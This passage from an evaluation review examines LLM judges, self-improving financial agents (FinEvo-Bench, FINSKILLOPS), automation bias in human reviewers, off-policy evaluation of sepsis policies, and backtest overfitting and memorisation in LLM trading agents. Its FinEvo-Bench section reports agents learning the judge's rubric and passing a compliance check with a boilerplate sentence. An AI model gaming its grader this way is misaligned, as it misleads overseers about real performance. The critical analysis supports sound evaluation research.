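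Agreement between model judges and physicians also varies unpredictably by task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on five clinical tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases scored with a 19-point rubric, Gemini's scores matched the physicians' 68% of the time, about as often as the physicians' scores matched each other. Claude's matched 28% of the time and GPT-5's 30%. On a set of questions about managing patients, Claude had the highest agreement of the three, at 84%, compared with 95% between physicians. A developer who checks a judge on one task can't assume that it will work on another.

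Buckley and colleagues then trained PrecepTron, a smaller judge, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on published diagnostic puzzles rose from 82% to 92%, which equals physicians' agreement with each other. It also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies without new human grading, and a hospital can run it without sending records elsewhere. A fixed judge also applies the same standard to every version of a system that changes often, whereas a new panel of physicians may apply a different one.

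But a automated grader that imitates a panel also repeats the panel's mistakes. Using PrecepTron as the grader, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens of each puzzle (about 40 words out of a typical 1,080). GPT-5 got credit for including the right diagnosis in a list of ten in 42% of cases, although only 12% of its first choices were right. With equally short openings, it scored at least 80% of the maximum on all four cases graded with the 19-point rubric. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the rubrics may reward good guesses. Human graders who followed the same rubrics would probably have rewarded them too.

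Model judges are particularly weak at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they miss omissions in clinical notes, where a missing allergy leaves no wrong sentence to mark down. They also grade the severity of omissions unreliably. When two generations of one model family graded the same 171 omissions, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.18). Of the 52 omissions that one model put in the middle category, the other rated 37 as critical. A written severity rubric made the grades much more consistent.

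Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 comparisons on which a specialised judging model was confident and wrong. Three language models repeated its answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). Independent errors would have produced about 50%. The median of the three was wrong in the same way on 82 of the 84 comparisons. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, but many labels would have to be wrong to explain the whole pattern.

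Some researchers instead let the judge collect evidence, for example by opening the files an agent changed or looking up a drug's current dosage. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for such judges on standard tests. Those tests mostly present fixed pairs of answers, so a judge has little need to look anything up. Collecting evidence might help more when reviewing a credit memo or a treatment plan.

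*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues that financial firms should calibrate model judges against human ratings and send cases with high disagreement to an expert instead of averaging the scores. This is a reasonable compromise, but it misses errors on which the judges agree.

### FinEvo-Bench: what did the agents learn?

Deng and colleagues' FinEvo-Bench compares financial agents that keep what they learn with agents that don't. Its 120 tasks come from 20 workflows, such as claim calculation and fund diagnosis, with six real cases in each. Before the experiments began, one expert drafted each rubric and a second tried it on all six cases. The ten hours per task also covered finding the cases, removing identifying details and writing reference answers.

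All four agents ran on the same language model, Qwen3.7-Max. After each task, a judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored the report and wrote notes on why it had lost points. The agent read the notes and updated its memory or skills. The control agents had the same model, task order and scoring, but kept nothing between tasks.

| Agent | Score with lessons kept | Gain over control | Fewer compliance issues per task | Gain on first three cases of a workflow | Gain on last three |
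|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 89.47 | 17.89 | 0.44 | 14.28 | 21.52 |
| Codex | 91.17 | 19.37 | 0.44 | 15.12 | 23.62 |
| Letta | 91.65 | 17.82 | 0.39 | 13.47 | 22.17 |
| GenericAgent | 83.34 | 9.33 | 0.12 | 6.28 | 12.38 |

The paired controls are a strength because the control agent did the same tasks in the same order, so easier tasks late in the sequence can't explain the gains. In all three shuffled orders, gains were larger after the agent had seen more cases of the same kind. The agents also didn't pick the highest-scoring of many candidate changes, which reduces the risk that the winner's curse inflated the gains.

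To check the judge, Deng and colleagues had one financial expert score all 120 reports from a complete run using the same rubrics. The expert's and judge's scores had an ICC of 0.95 and differed by 1.6 points on average and 5 at most. Errors of that size could hardly produce gains of 9.33 to 19.37 points. But the check covered only one run, so it doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate on reports from agents that kept their lessons and agents that didn't.

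The harder problem is that the same judge wrote the notes and gave the final scores, and all six cases in a workflow shared one rubric. After one task, the judge noted that the agent hadn't calculated how much each factor contributed to a change in return on equity. The agent added the formulas to its skill, and that calculation is worth four points on every later case in the workflow. The agent was learning useful analysis, much as a trainee analyst would, but it was also learning the rubric, and the experiment can't separate the two.

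Two of the results suggest that the marking scheme mattered. Every agent improved more in report quality, by 6.85 to 18.17 percentage points, than in evidence, analysis or conclusions. Agents that received the judge's notes also scored 3.95 to 7.93 points higher than agents that received a complete reference answer. Deng and colleagues attribute this gap to the notes identifying specific weaknesses, while a reference answer shows only one valid solution. That may be right, but notes on lost points also show agents what the judge will reward next time.

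The fall in compliance issues should be interpreted with similar care. The checks cover only the finished report. Some are substantial, such as whether the agent invented a financial figure. Another requires the report to state that it isn't a final credit decision, and an agent can pass it every time by including the same stock sentence.

One case shows that the score does not measure loan outcomes. A fast-growing materials company wants a credit line of 120 million yuan, although its operations lost 80 million yuan in cash and its unpaid customer bills rose by 75%. The reference answer recommends 60 million yuan for one year, with collateral. A report that recommends another amount can still earn full marks if it justifies the figure and addresses the risks. The financial health rating and the recommendation are each worth three of the 100 points. The expert applied these same criteria,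 so the 0.95 does not measure whether the borrower would have repaid either.

A blind comparison would better test what the agents learned. Experts who had seen neither the rubric nor the notes could choose between a report from an agent that kept its lessons and one from its control.

### FINSKILLOPS: a review route with no reviewer

In *FINSKILLOPS*, Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about the reports companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and must approve each change before using it. When a type of mistake recurs, the system drafts a skill to prevent it. It adds the skill only if the skill improves results on the cases it targets, makes no correct answer wrong in a protected set of 120 questions, and stays inactive on control questions outside its scope. The design also sends high-risk or unclear candidates to a financial expert.

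Over 12 rounds the system proposed 33 changes and accepted six. The other 27 were refused, deferred or withdrawn. Five candidates failed on the protected set, where they broke seven answers in total. One of the five, Table Row Lock, stopped the system from adding up figures across rows when a question required it. On a separate set of 200 questions, the share of answers that were not fully correct fell from 20.0% to 12.5%. Ma and colleagues also changed how the system selected skills and diagnosed failures during those rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the skills.

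No financial expert was available. Ma and colleagues write in an appendix that the expert route "defaulted to pass", so an unclear candidate that cleared the automatic checks faced no further check. They don't report how many candidates this affected. The 27 non-promotions are therefore evidence only about the automatic checks, though a reader who saw just that number and the design might attribute them to a demanding human reviewer.

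Those checks seem to have some value. In a separate experiment, a version without the protected set improved more on the targeted cases but broke three protected answers, and it scored 0.23 lower on a five-point scale. On two public benchmarks, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The checks depend on a model judge, which Ma and colleagues compared with two annotators from their own group on 150 answers. Both annotators had financial backgrounds, but neither was an expert. On whether an answer was correct, their kappa was 0.85 with each other and 0.83 and 0.84 with the judge. This agreement is good, but it was measured on questions with reference answers. Candidates go to the expert because their risks are unclear, so the agreement is weak support for letting one through without expert review. Holding such a candidate until someone can read it would be slower, but it would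 at least show that a reviewer was missing.

### Reviewers defer to AI

Filling the post wouldn't guarantee an independent check, because people tend to go along with an AI's suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, and the first ten were always right to build trust, so the drop may be smaller with a real product.

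Training doesn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. Those whose advice contained errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those who got error-free advice.

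Time pressure and extra effort appear to make people defer more to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts relied more on AI suggestions when they were short of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra work. A reviewer near the end of a long queue of proposed changes is likely to be both tired and hurried, though neither study measured fatigue directly.

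People in these experiments made diagnoses or labeled data rather than approving changes to a system, but reviewers of such changes are in a similar position. They receive each proposal with the system's own explanation of what went wrong and why the new skill will fix it, and refusing usually takes more work than clicking "approve". Reviewers could record their own view of a failure before they see that explanation. Developers could also add known bad changes to the queue and count how many the reviewers approve, which would measure their vigilance.

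Warnings can help physicians review AI recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six cases, and half of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and it scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light was an average of ratings by three other language models. If those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green for a wrong recommendation.

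## What can a replay of past data show about a system that acts?

Expert review leaves out what happens to the patient. Old records contain real outcomes, so running a system on them could be an easy way to fill this gap, depending on what the system is for.

Actual electricity demand is recorded whatever anyone predicted, so a researcher can replay ten years of data and measure a forecast's error on every day. But if a doctor gave a patient a litre of fluid and the patient died, the record doesn't show what would have happened with half a litre. Researchers call that missing outcome the counterfactual.

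A replay can still work for actions that barely affect the world, provided the system hasn't memorised the history. Someone who buys 100 shares in a large company hardly moves the price, so the price history shows fairly well what buying, selling or waiting would have earned. A very large order would have moved the price, so the recorded prices don't show what it would have earned. Almost every dose in intensive care raises the same problem, because it changes the patient's blood pressure and therefore the later measurements and decisions. Engineers can calculate how a power grid would have responded to a different switching action, but nobody has a comparably reliable simulator of a patient.

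### Reweighting the records

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the missing outcomes. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from the information available at the time. The aim is to estimate how well a new policy would do, using records of people who followed another one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) sets out the basic method, importance sampling. For each step of a patient's record, the researcher computes

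*ρ* = *π*(*a* | *s*) / *b*(*a* | *s*)

where *s* is the patient's recorded state, *a* is the action the doctor took, *π* is the new policy's probability of taking that action and *b* is the doctors' probability of taking it. Multiplying the ratios for all steps gives the record's weight, *w*. If *G* is the outcome, say 1 for survival and 0 for death, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is the average of *w* × *G* over all records. Suppose doctors give a drug to a quarter of patients in some state and the new policy always gives it. Each patient who got the drug then counts four times, to stand in for the three who didn't, and the others count zero.

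The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold. The first is that the researcher knows *b*. A website that picks articles at random can log the probabilities, but doctors don't record theirs, so researchers have to estimate them, and the errors multiply from step to step. The second is overlap, which means that doctors must sometimes have taken each action the new policy would take, in the same state. Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a policy may recommend rare actions where the data offer the least support.

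The last assumption, no hidden confounding, is the hardest to check. It means that nothing missing from the record affected both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 of them look much sicker to the doctor at the bedside. The doctor gives a drug to 40 of those 50 and to 10 of the others. If the drug does nothing, and 40% of the sicker patients and 10% of the others die, then 17 of the 50 treated patients die (34%), compared with 8 of the 50 untreated patients (16%). Even with more records like these, importance sampling would predict 16% mortality for a policy of never giving the drug, when the true figure is 25%.

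Confounding also affects a simpler comparison, which checks whether patients did better when their care happened to resemble a system's advice. After weighting, patients whose ventilator settings were closer to those VentPilot recommended had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a Seoul hospital and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that nobody had assigned those patients to treatment guided by VentPilot. Patients who are easier to ventilate may also be easier to treat in line with its recommendations.

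Many studies use a doubly robust estimate, which adds a model that predicts outcomes. For a single decision, each patient contributes

*m*(*s*, *π*) + *w* × (*G* − *m*(*s*, *a*))

where *m*(*s*, *π*) is the predicted outcome under the new policy and *m*(*s*, *a*) is the prediction for the treatment the patient actually got. The model supplies an answer for everyone, and the weighted records correct its mistakes. For a sequence of decisions, researchers apply the correction at every step. With enough data, the average is right if either the weights or the model is right. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in critical care, used this method because importance sampling alone is unstable. It doesn't remove hidden confounding, since both parts rely on the same records. In the example above, the outcome model would also predict 16%.

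### How many records are left?

Suppose a new policy always picks the same action in the same state and matches the logged action 80% of the time. If the matches are independent, about 1.2% of records (0.8²⁰) match at all 20 steps. Out of 10,000 records, about 115 count and the rest get a weight of zero. If 20% of such patients die, the standard error of the mortality estimate is 3.7 percentage points with 115 records, compared with 0.4 with all 10,000. A study with 115 usable records could easily miss a fall in deaths from 20% to 15%. A policy that matches 95% of the time would keep about 3,600 records, but it would differ very little from what doctors already do.

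The loss is usually worse, because the surviving records don't count equally. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

Four patients with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 4. If one has a weight of 97 and the others have 1 each, the ESS is 1.06, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient.

Real studies come close to this. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an ESS of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, for one learned policy on anti-clotting treatment after stroke, and cites 10% as a common minimum. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) tests a language model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's ESS was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total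 weight. Lee et al. also capped extreme ratios, which makes an estimate steadier but biases it. The cap changed 47% of the single-step ratios.

Lee et al. note that the 1.9 doesn't describe the data behind their separate, model-based estimate. Such estimates avoid extreme weights but depend on a model being right about treatments that rarely appear in the records. Comparing the two kinds of estimate is a useful check. In the stroke study they differed by 0.055, which exceeded the limit of 0.02 that the researchers had set. The difference fell to 0.007 after the researchers adjusted the outcome measure for confounding. Zhao's warning still applies, because estimators that agree may share false assumptions.

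### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute about such an evaluation concerns sepsis. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that lead to the highest reward. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps, sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, and counted survival as +100 and death as −100. The system looked for the best dose in each state among those doctors had given fairly often. It learned from admissions to one Boston hospital, and its policy did not change afterwards.

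On 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, the AI policy had an estimated median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The estimates used weighted importance sampling, a version that divides by the weights to make them steadier. Mortality was also lowest among patients who had received doses close to those the AI recommended. Imperial College London told the public in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time.

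Taken literally, a value of 84.5 means that fewer than 8% of patients would have died, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. According to the 2018 paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality. Halving mortality by adjusting two familiar drugs would be extraordinary, so the size of the effect is a reason to suspect the estimate. Testing at new hospitals guarded against choosing a model from the 500 candidates that had scored well by chance, but not against a bias in the method.

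Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that a policy of giving no drugs also outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models. They attributed this to the weighting, which gives almost no weight to a patient's record when the AI would have treated that patient very differently. Deaths that occurred despite good care therefore lower the doctors' score but barely affect the score of an AI that would have chosen a very different treatment.

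They also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, which makes the drug look unnecessary. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed too low for hours while their version recommended nothing.

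In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the rebuilt system was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and that one patient proves nothing. Both points are fair. They also argued that the no-drug policy scored well because the method evaluates it using only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy can't have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

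In that reply, Komorowski and colleagues explain the odd result but concede the main criticism. If the no-drug policy's score depends on which patients happened to go without the drug, every other policy's score also depends on which patients happened to get the treatment it recommends. Recommending more vasopressors rules out only one form of this bias. Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that in over two-thirds of the states, doctors had chosen the AI's preferred dose more than 5% of the time. That is little overlap for a sequence of decisions, since a 5% match at each of three steps leaves one record in 8,000 that matches at all three. They agreed that "little inference can be drawn" where the AI and the doctors differ, and that the system needed prospective testing on new patients before clinical use.

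### What later work found

Later research mostly supports the critics on the method. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could score very high, because doctors rarely do that and the records of those who died would carry little weight in the estimate. The researchers therefore chose not to use off-policy evaluation. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) adds that doctors who know more than the record contains would probably get better results than the AI even if their estimated value is lower. Newer sepsis models haven't settled the matter because researchers evaluate them in the same way, as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) observes.

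Later work also supports the objection to four-hour steps. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best overall results with steps of one or two hours, although they also had to rely on off-policy evaluation. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* avoided that limitation by running a simulated trial, where the result of each action can be observed. Models trained on regular time steps performed poorly on irregular ones, and a replay of data cut into the same regular steps didn't show this problem.

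None of this shows that the AI Clinician's advice was bad. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* compared the AI's doses with the doctors' in four situations it defined as hazardous. The AI made fewer unsafe decisions in three of them, with no significant difference in the fourth. A replay can show whether a dose breaks a safety rule, because that doesn't depend on what happens next. Whether the advice saves lives is still unknown. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2*, a study of the system running in real time in intensive care, dates from February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. The study was observational, so it couldn't have settled the question.

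A more recent case comes closer to testing replay against experiment. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning on the records of 14,453 patients to decide when to add vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor. As Lesnick summarises the results, the rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients instead of 31%, and slightly earlier. Patients treated in line with the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. A rule that picks the right patients could still help, since the reported comparison was of earlier and later use in general. But the trial makes it more likely that the lower odds of death came at least partly from differences between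 the patients rather than their treatment.

### Replaying a system that learns

The AI Clinician was the easier case, because its policy didn't change during the test. A self-evolving system has no single policy to weigh, so the replay has to reproduce its learning as well. A sound test moves forward through the records:

1. Choose a start date, and build and tune the system using only earlier data.
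2. Take the next case and show the system only what was available at that moment. The AI Clinician failed here in a small way, since it saw some laboratory results before doctors would have had them.
3. Store the system's decision, along with the version that made it, before revealing anything further.
4. Release each outcome on the date when it would have become known.
5. Let the system update itself on the outcomes released so far, then move to the next case.

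Splitting the records at random would let the system learn from 2025 data before being tested on 2023 data. Zhao notes that random splits also hide changes in hospitals and medical practice.

The delay in step 4 can matter a lot. If the outcome is survival at 90 days and a hospital admits ten patients a day, the system will handle about 900 patients before the first survival is confirmed. Deaths are known sooner, so a system that updates as soon as each outcome is known will at first learn only from deaths. Waiting 90 days before using any patient's outcome avoids this. Benchmarks often have no such delay. The agents in FinEvo-Bench received notes on each credit memo straight away, while a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

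Even with the right timing, the system learns from other people's decisions. If its week-three version would have raised a dose, the records contain no patient who got the higher dose because of that advice, so the week-four version can't learn from the result. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) solved this problem for a website in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. Yahoo had shown some visitors articles chosen at random. In the replay, the learning algorithm picks an article for each visitor in turn. If its choice matches the article the visitor saw, the algorithm learns whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise, the replay skips that visitor.

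This gives an unbiased estimate, and Li and colleagues found that it agreed well with tests on live traffic. The method works because the choice was random and one visitor's click doesn't depend on what earlier visitors saw. It also uses up data quickly, since with 20 articles to choose from, 100,000 visits yield only about 5,000 that the algorithm can learn from. The method doesn't carry over directly to a patient's treatment, which involves a sequence of choices, none of them random.

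A long replay can also provide less evidence than its length suggests. Replaying a thousand patients in date order gives a thousand decisions but only one learning trajectory. A few unusual cases in the first month may lead the system to write a bad rule that affects hundreds of later decisions, so those decisions aren't independent tests of whether the system learns well. Repeating the replay with different random settings shows how much the system's own randomness matters, but every run still uses the same patients in the same order.

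*Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (Nicol, Mary and Preux, 2014) proposed resampling the log to make better use of it. This works when visitors are interchangeable, but resampling patients or market days can put later events before earlier ones and erase the changes that the system is supposed to adapt to. Separate histories are better evidence. For example, the 128 hospitals in the AI Clinician's test data could in principle have provided 128 learning trajectories, although hospitals that follow the same guidelines and face the same epidemics aren't fully independent.

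## Do the backtested profits of trading agents last?

The profits that AI trading agents make on old prices usually shrink or disappear when researchers test the agents on more stocks, longer periods or newer data, even though price history should be a good testing ground for small trades. A few results have held up so far, but only in simulation.

### What a trading backtest measures

A trading backtest usually moves through old market data a day at a time. The strategy chooses its trades, and the program fills them at the next available price, subtracts costs and updates the value of the account. (Banks also backtest their risk models, but there they compare predicted losses with actual ones.)

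Researchers usually summarise the result with the Sharpe ratio:

SR = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns

If a fund earns 10% a year, cash earns 4% and the fund's annual returns have a standard deviation of 12%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) measured a ratio of 0.85 for holding an S&P 500 index fund from 2017 to 2025.

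A measured Sharpe ratio is a noisy estimate. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the annualized estimate has a standard error of about 1/√*Y* after *Y* years, which is 1 after one year and 0.45 after five. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, which would please many investors, needs about 11 years of data before its expected estimate is two standard errors above zero.

### How a backtest overstates profits

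The most serious fault is look-ahead bias. A simple example is using a day's closing price to decide on a trade at noon that day. The bias also arises when researchers test an agent on Tesla and Amazon because those companies are famous today. Nobody in 2010 knew which companies would become famous.

Survivorship bias is a related problem. A researcher who tests a strategy on the past prices of today's S&P 500 companies leaves out firms that went bankrupt or dropped out of the index. Older studies of investment funds estimated the distortion from survivorship bias at 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year.

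Small trading costs add up. If every purchase or sale costs 0.03% of its value, an agent that sells its whole portfolio each day and buys another pays that twice a day, or about 15% a year. Large orders also move the price against the trader, an effect called market impact. Under a common square-root rule, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far, so its total impact cost is eight times as high. A strategy that is profitable with $10,000 may therefore not be profitable with $100 million.

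Many published tests are also very short. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists nine trading systems, including FinMem and TradingAgents. FinMem's developers tested it on five stocks for six months, and TradingAgents' developers tested theirs on three stocks for three months. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from three months of returns has a standard error of about 2.

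### The best of 100 strategies with no skill

The remaining fault is trying many strategies and reporting only the best, which is the winner's curse again. Suppose an agent tries 100 independent strategies, none with any skill. Over one year, each measured Sharpe ratio is roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 would be about 2.5 on average, three times what Gençay measured for the S&P 500 fund. Over five years, luck averages out more, and the highest would be about 1.1 on average.

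These figures come from a formula that David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published in 2014:

SR₀ = √*V* × [(1 − *γ*) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

Here *N* is the number of trials, *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, *γ* is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With 100 trials, the bracketed term is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. For a one-year backtest, *V* is 1, so SR₀ is 2.53. For a five-year backtest, *V* is 1/5, so SR₀ is 1.13.

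The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) compares a strategy's result with that threshold:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s*·SR + (*k* − 1)·SR²/4)]

*T* is the number of returns, and their skewness *s* and kurtosis *k* correct for lopsided returns and extreme days. SR and SR₀ must both be per period, such as per day. A DSR of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was only SR₀ would show a Sharpe ratio at least as high as SR 5% of the time. Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns. Its DSR is about 0.80, and it would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 to reach 0.95. A single strategy chosen in advance would have needed only 0.74.

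The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) measures how often the strategy that does best on some of the data does no better than the median on the rest. In Gençay's version, a program cuts the history into 16 blocks and goes through all 12,870 ways of choosing eight. Each time, it finds the best strategy on the chosen eight blocks and ranks that strategy on the other eight. If the winner is best only by luck, the expected PBO is about one half.

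Both measures require a record of everything the agent tried. *AgonAlpha* (2026), which describes a strategy-search system, reports that none of the earlier systems in its comparison was published with all of its prompts, search decisions, reviews and exact formulas. Outsiders therefore can't easily work out how many trials preceded a published result.

### Two agents over twenty years

Li, Kim and colleagues built FINSABER, a backtesting system that includes companies later removed from the stock exchange and picks stocks by fixed rules. They tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, which read news and prices and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold.

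The first test covered a six-month period from an earlier study. FinMem's reported return on Tesla was 61.8%, but the rerun earned 5.3% with GPT-4o as the underlying model and 19.9% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both versions still beat holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%, but on Microsoft they did worse than holding the stock.

The longer test covered members of the S&P 500 from 2004 to 2024. When FINSABER picked five stocks at random for each period, 91 in all, buying and holding them gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The gap was statistically significant for both agents and remained so when FINSABER instead picked stocks with strong recent returns or low volatility.

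FinAgent's one attractive result was on stocks with strong recent returns, where it earned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for holding them. But it took more risk per unit of return, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.10, against 0.38 for holding the stocks. Its alpha, the return left over after accounting for its exposure to the market, was 6.6% with a p-value of 0.35, so luck could easily explain it.

Li, Kim and colleagues also conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The claim about falling markets is weaker than it sounds, because they define a bear year as one in which the index fell by at least 20%, and 2008 appears to be the only such year in the period.

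The study tests only two agents, each trading one stock at a time rather than managing a portfolio. Newer agents may do better. But these two did worse than buying and holding even though their language models' training data probably covered much of the test period, which should have helped them.

### When the model has already read the answers

One fault in backtests is specific to language models. A backtest can withhold every later price and news story from an agent, but a model trained in 2024 was already trained on reports that Nvidia's shares soared in 2023. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this parametric look-ahead bias because the knowledge is in the model's weights, or parameters, where checking the backtest's data won't reveal it.

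*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much market history GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 had memorized. It used 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as what a stock's closing price was on a given date. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how stocks reacted to events. A price answer got full marks only if it was within 1% of the correct figure.

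They then tested whether five trading agents used the information they were shown. They removed key events, replaced price histories or altered indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This is consistent with memorisation, although some of the changes may not have justified a different prediction.

The most direct test compared the agents' performance in the middle of 2021 and the second half of 2024, before and after GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023. The market rose by about 13% in both periods, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

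*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) ran a similar comparison with controls. Each model managed a portfolio of five large technology stocks, and the table shows how many percentage points its return was above or below the return from buying and holding the same stocks. Pitinf-Large is a commercial "point-in-time" model with an effective training cutoff of January 2020, so both periods came after its training data.

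| Model or rule | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the test is small. The models rebalanced once a month, so each period contains six decisions. Random trading, which can't benefit from memorisation, also did 10 points worse in the second period. DeepSeek's stated cutoff is July 2024, so its training data may include the start of that period. Given these results and the recall tests, memorisation probably caused some of the decline, but how much is unclear.

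### Can researchers remove the memory?

| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Test only after the training cutoff | Uses events the model can't have read about | The period is short, and each newer model shortens it |
| Hide company names and tickers | Removes the most obvious cue | The model may recognise the company from other details |
| Tell the model to ignore later events | Costs nothing | The model may not be able to comply |
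| Use a point-in-time model | Gives a longer clean period | Someone must verify that no later text got into its training |
| Suppress recall as the model answers | Allows tests on old data with an existing model | Removes only part of the memory, and may remove useful knowledge |

Li, Wang and Ma developed FinCAD for the last of these. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score. FinCAD computes the scores twice, once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers, and combines them:

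adjusted score = (1 + *α*) × score with data − *α* × score from memory

Suppose the data give "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, while memory gives "buy" 3 and "sell" 0. Without a correction, the model would choose "buy" over "sell" 73% of the time. With *α* = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the two choices are equally likely. FinCAD raises *α* when the model is unusually confident about a stock on a particular date, and sets it to zero when the model is no more confident than its average for that stock.

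On five famous stocks from 2010 to 2020, FinCAD cut the final value of Qwen2.5-14B's accounts by an average of 45%, and by 78% on Nvidia. In 2025, after the cutoff, it changed the average by less than 2%. The cut was only 0.9% for the brewer Boston Beer, a less famous company. These are roughly the effects a correction for memory would be expected to have. Even without the correction, Qwen2.5-14B ended with less than buy-and-hold on all five famous stocks, so knowing some of the history doesn't guarantee that an agent will trade well on it. This may be why FINSABER's agents did poorly despite having the same advantage.

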